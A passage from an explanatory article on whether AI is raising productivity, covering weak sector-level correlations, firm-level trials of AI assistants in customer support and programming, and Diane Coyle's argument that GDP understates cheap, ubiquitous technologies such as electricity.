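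Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms used AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but as Syverson acknowledges, dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. The later period also includes three years before ChatGPT. Sectors such as information may already have been improving, and may have adopted AI because they were good at using new software.

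Studies inside firms can identify causes much better, especially when researchers assign the tool at random. Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent, mostly by helping new workers. But in a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results. Both studies tested far weaker systems than those of late 2026, so the slowdown in particular may no longer hold. Frey argues more broadly that someone still has to check the work when mistakes have serious consequences. Neither study measures the national effect, which also depends on how many people do similar work and what they do with the time they save.

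### What GDP leaves out

A technology's share of GDP can greatly understate its importance. The economist Diane Coyle points out in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that electricity generation is only about 2 per cent of British GDP and printing 0.5 per cent, although the modern economy could not exist without them. Their shares are small partly because they became so cheap. In the mid-nineteenth century, a person had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work.

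GDP counts what people pay for light, which is much less than they would pay to avoid sitting in the dark. If AI makes legal advice or tutoring almost free, spending on them could fall while people get more of both. Statisticians would record the gain only if they adjusted prices for the quality and amount of advice people received, which is difficult for a service that used to come from a person. Some of AI's benefits could therefore be missing from the productivity figures.

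Coyle thinks growth depends on whether people care about the problems a technology solves, and she doesn't conclude that AI is raising growth without it showing in the statistics. As AI became cheap, its share of the economy would shrink, as electricity's did, even if nearly every business depended on it.
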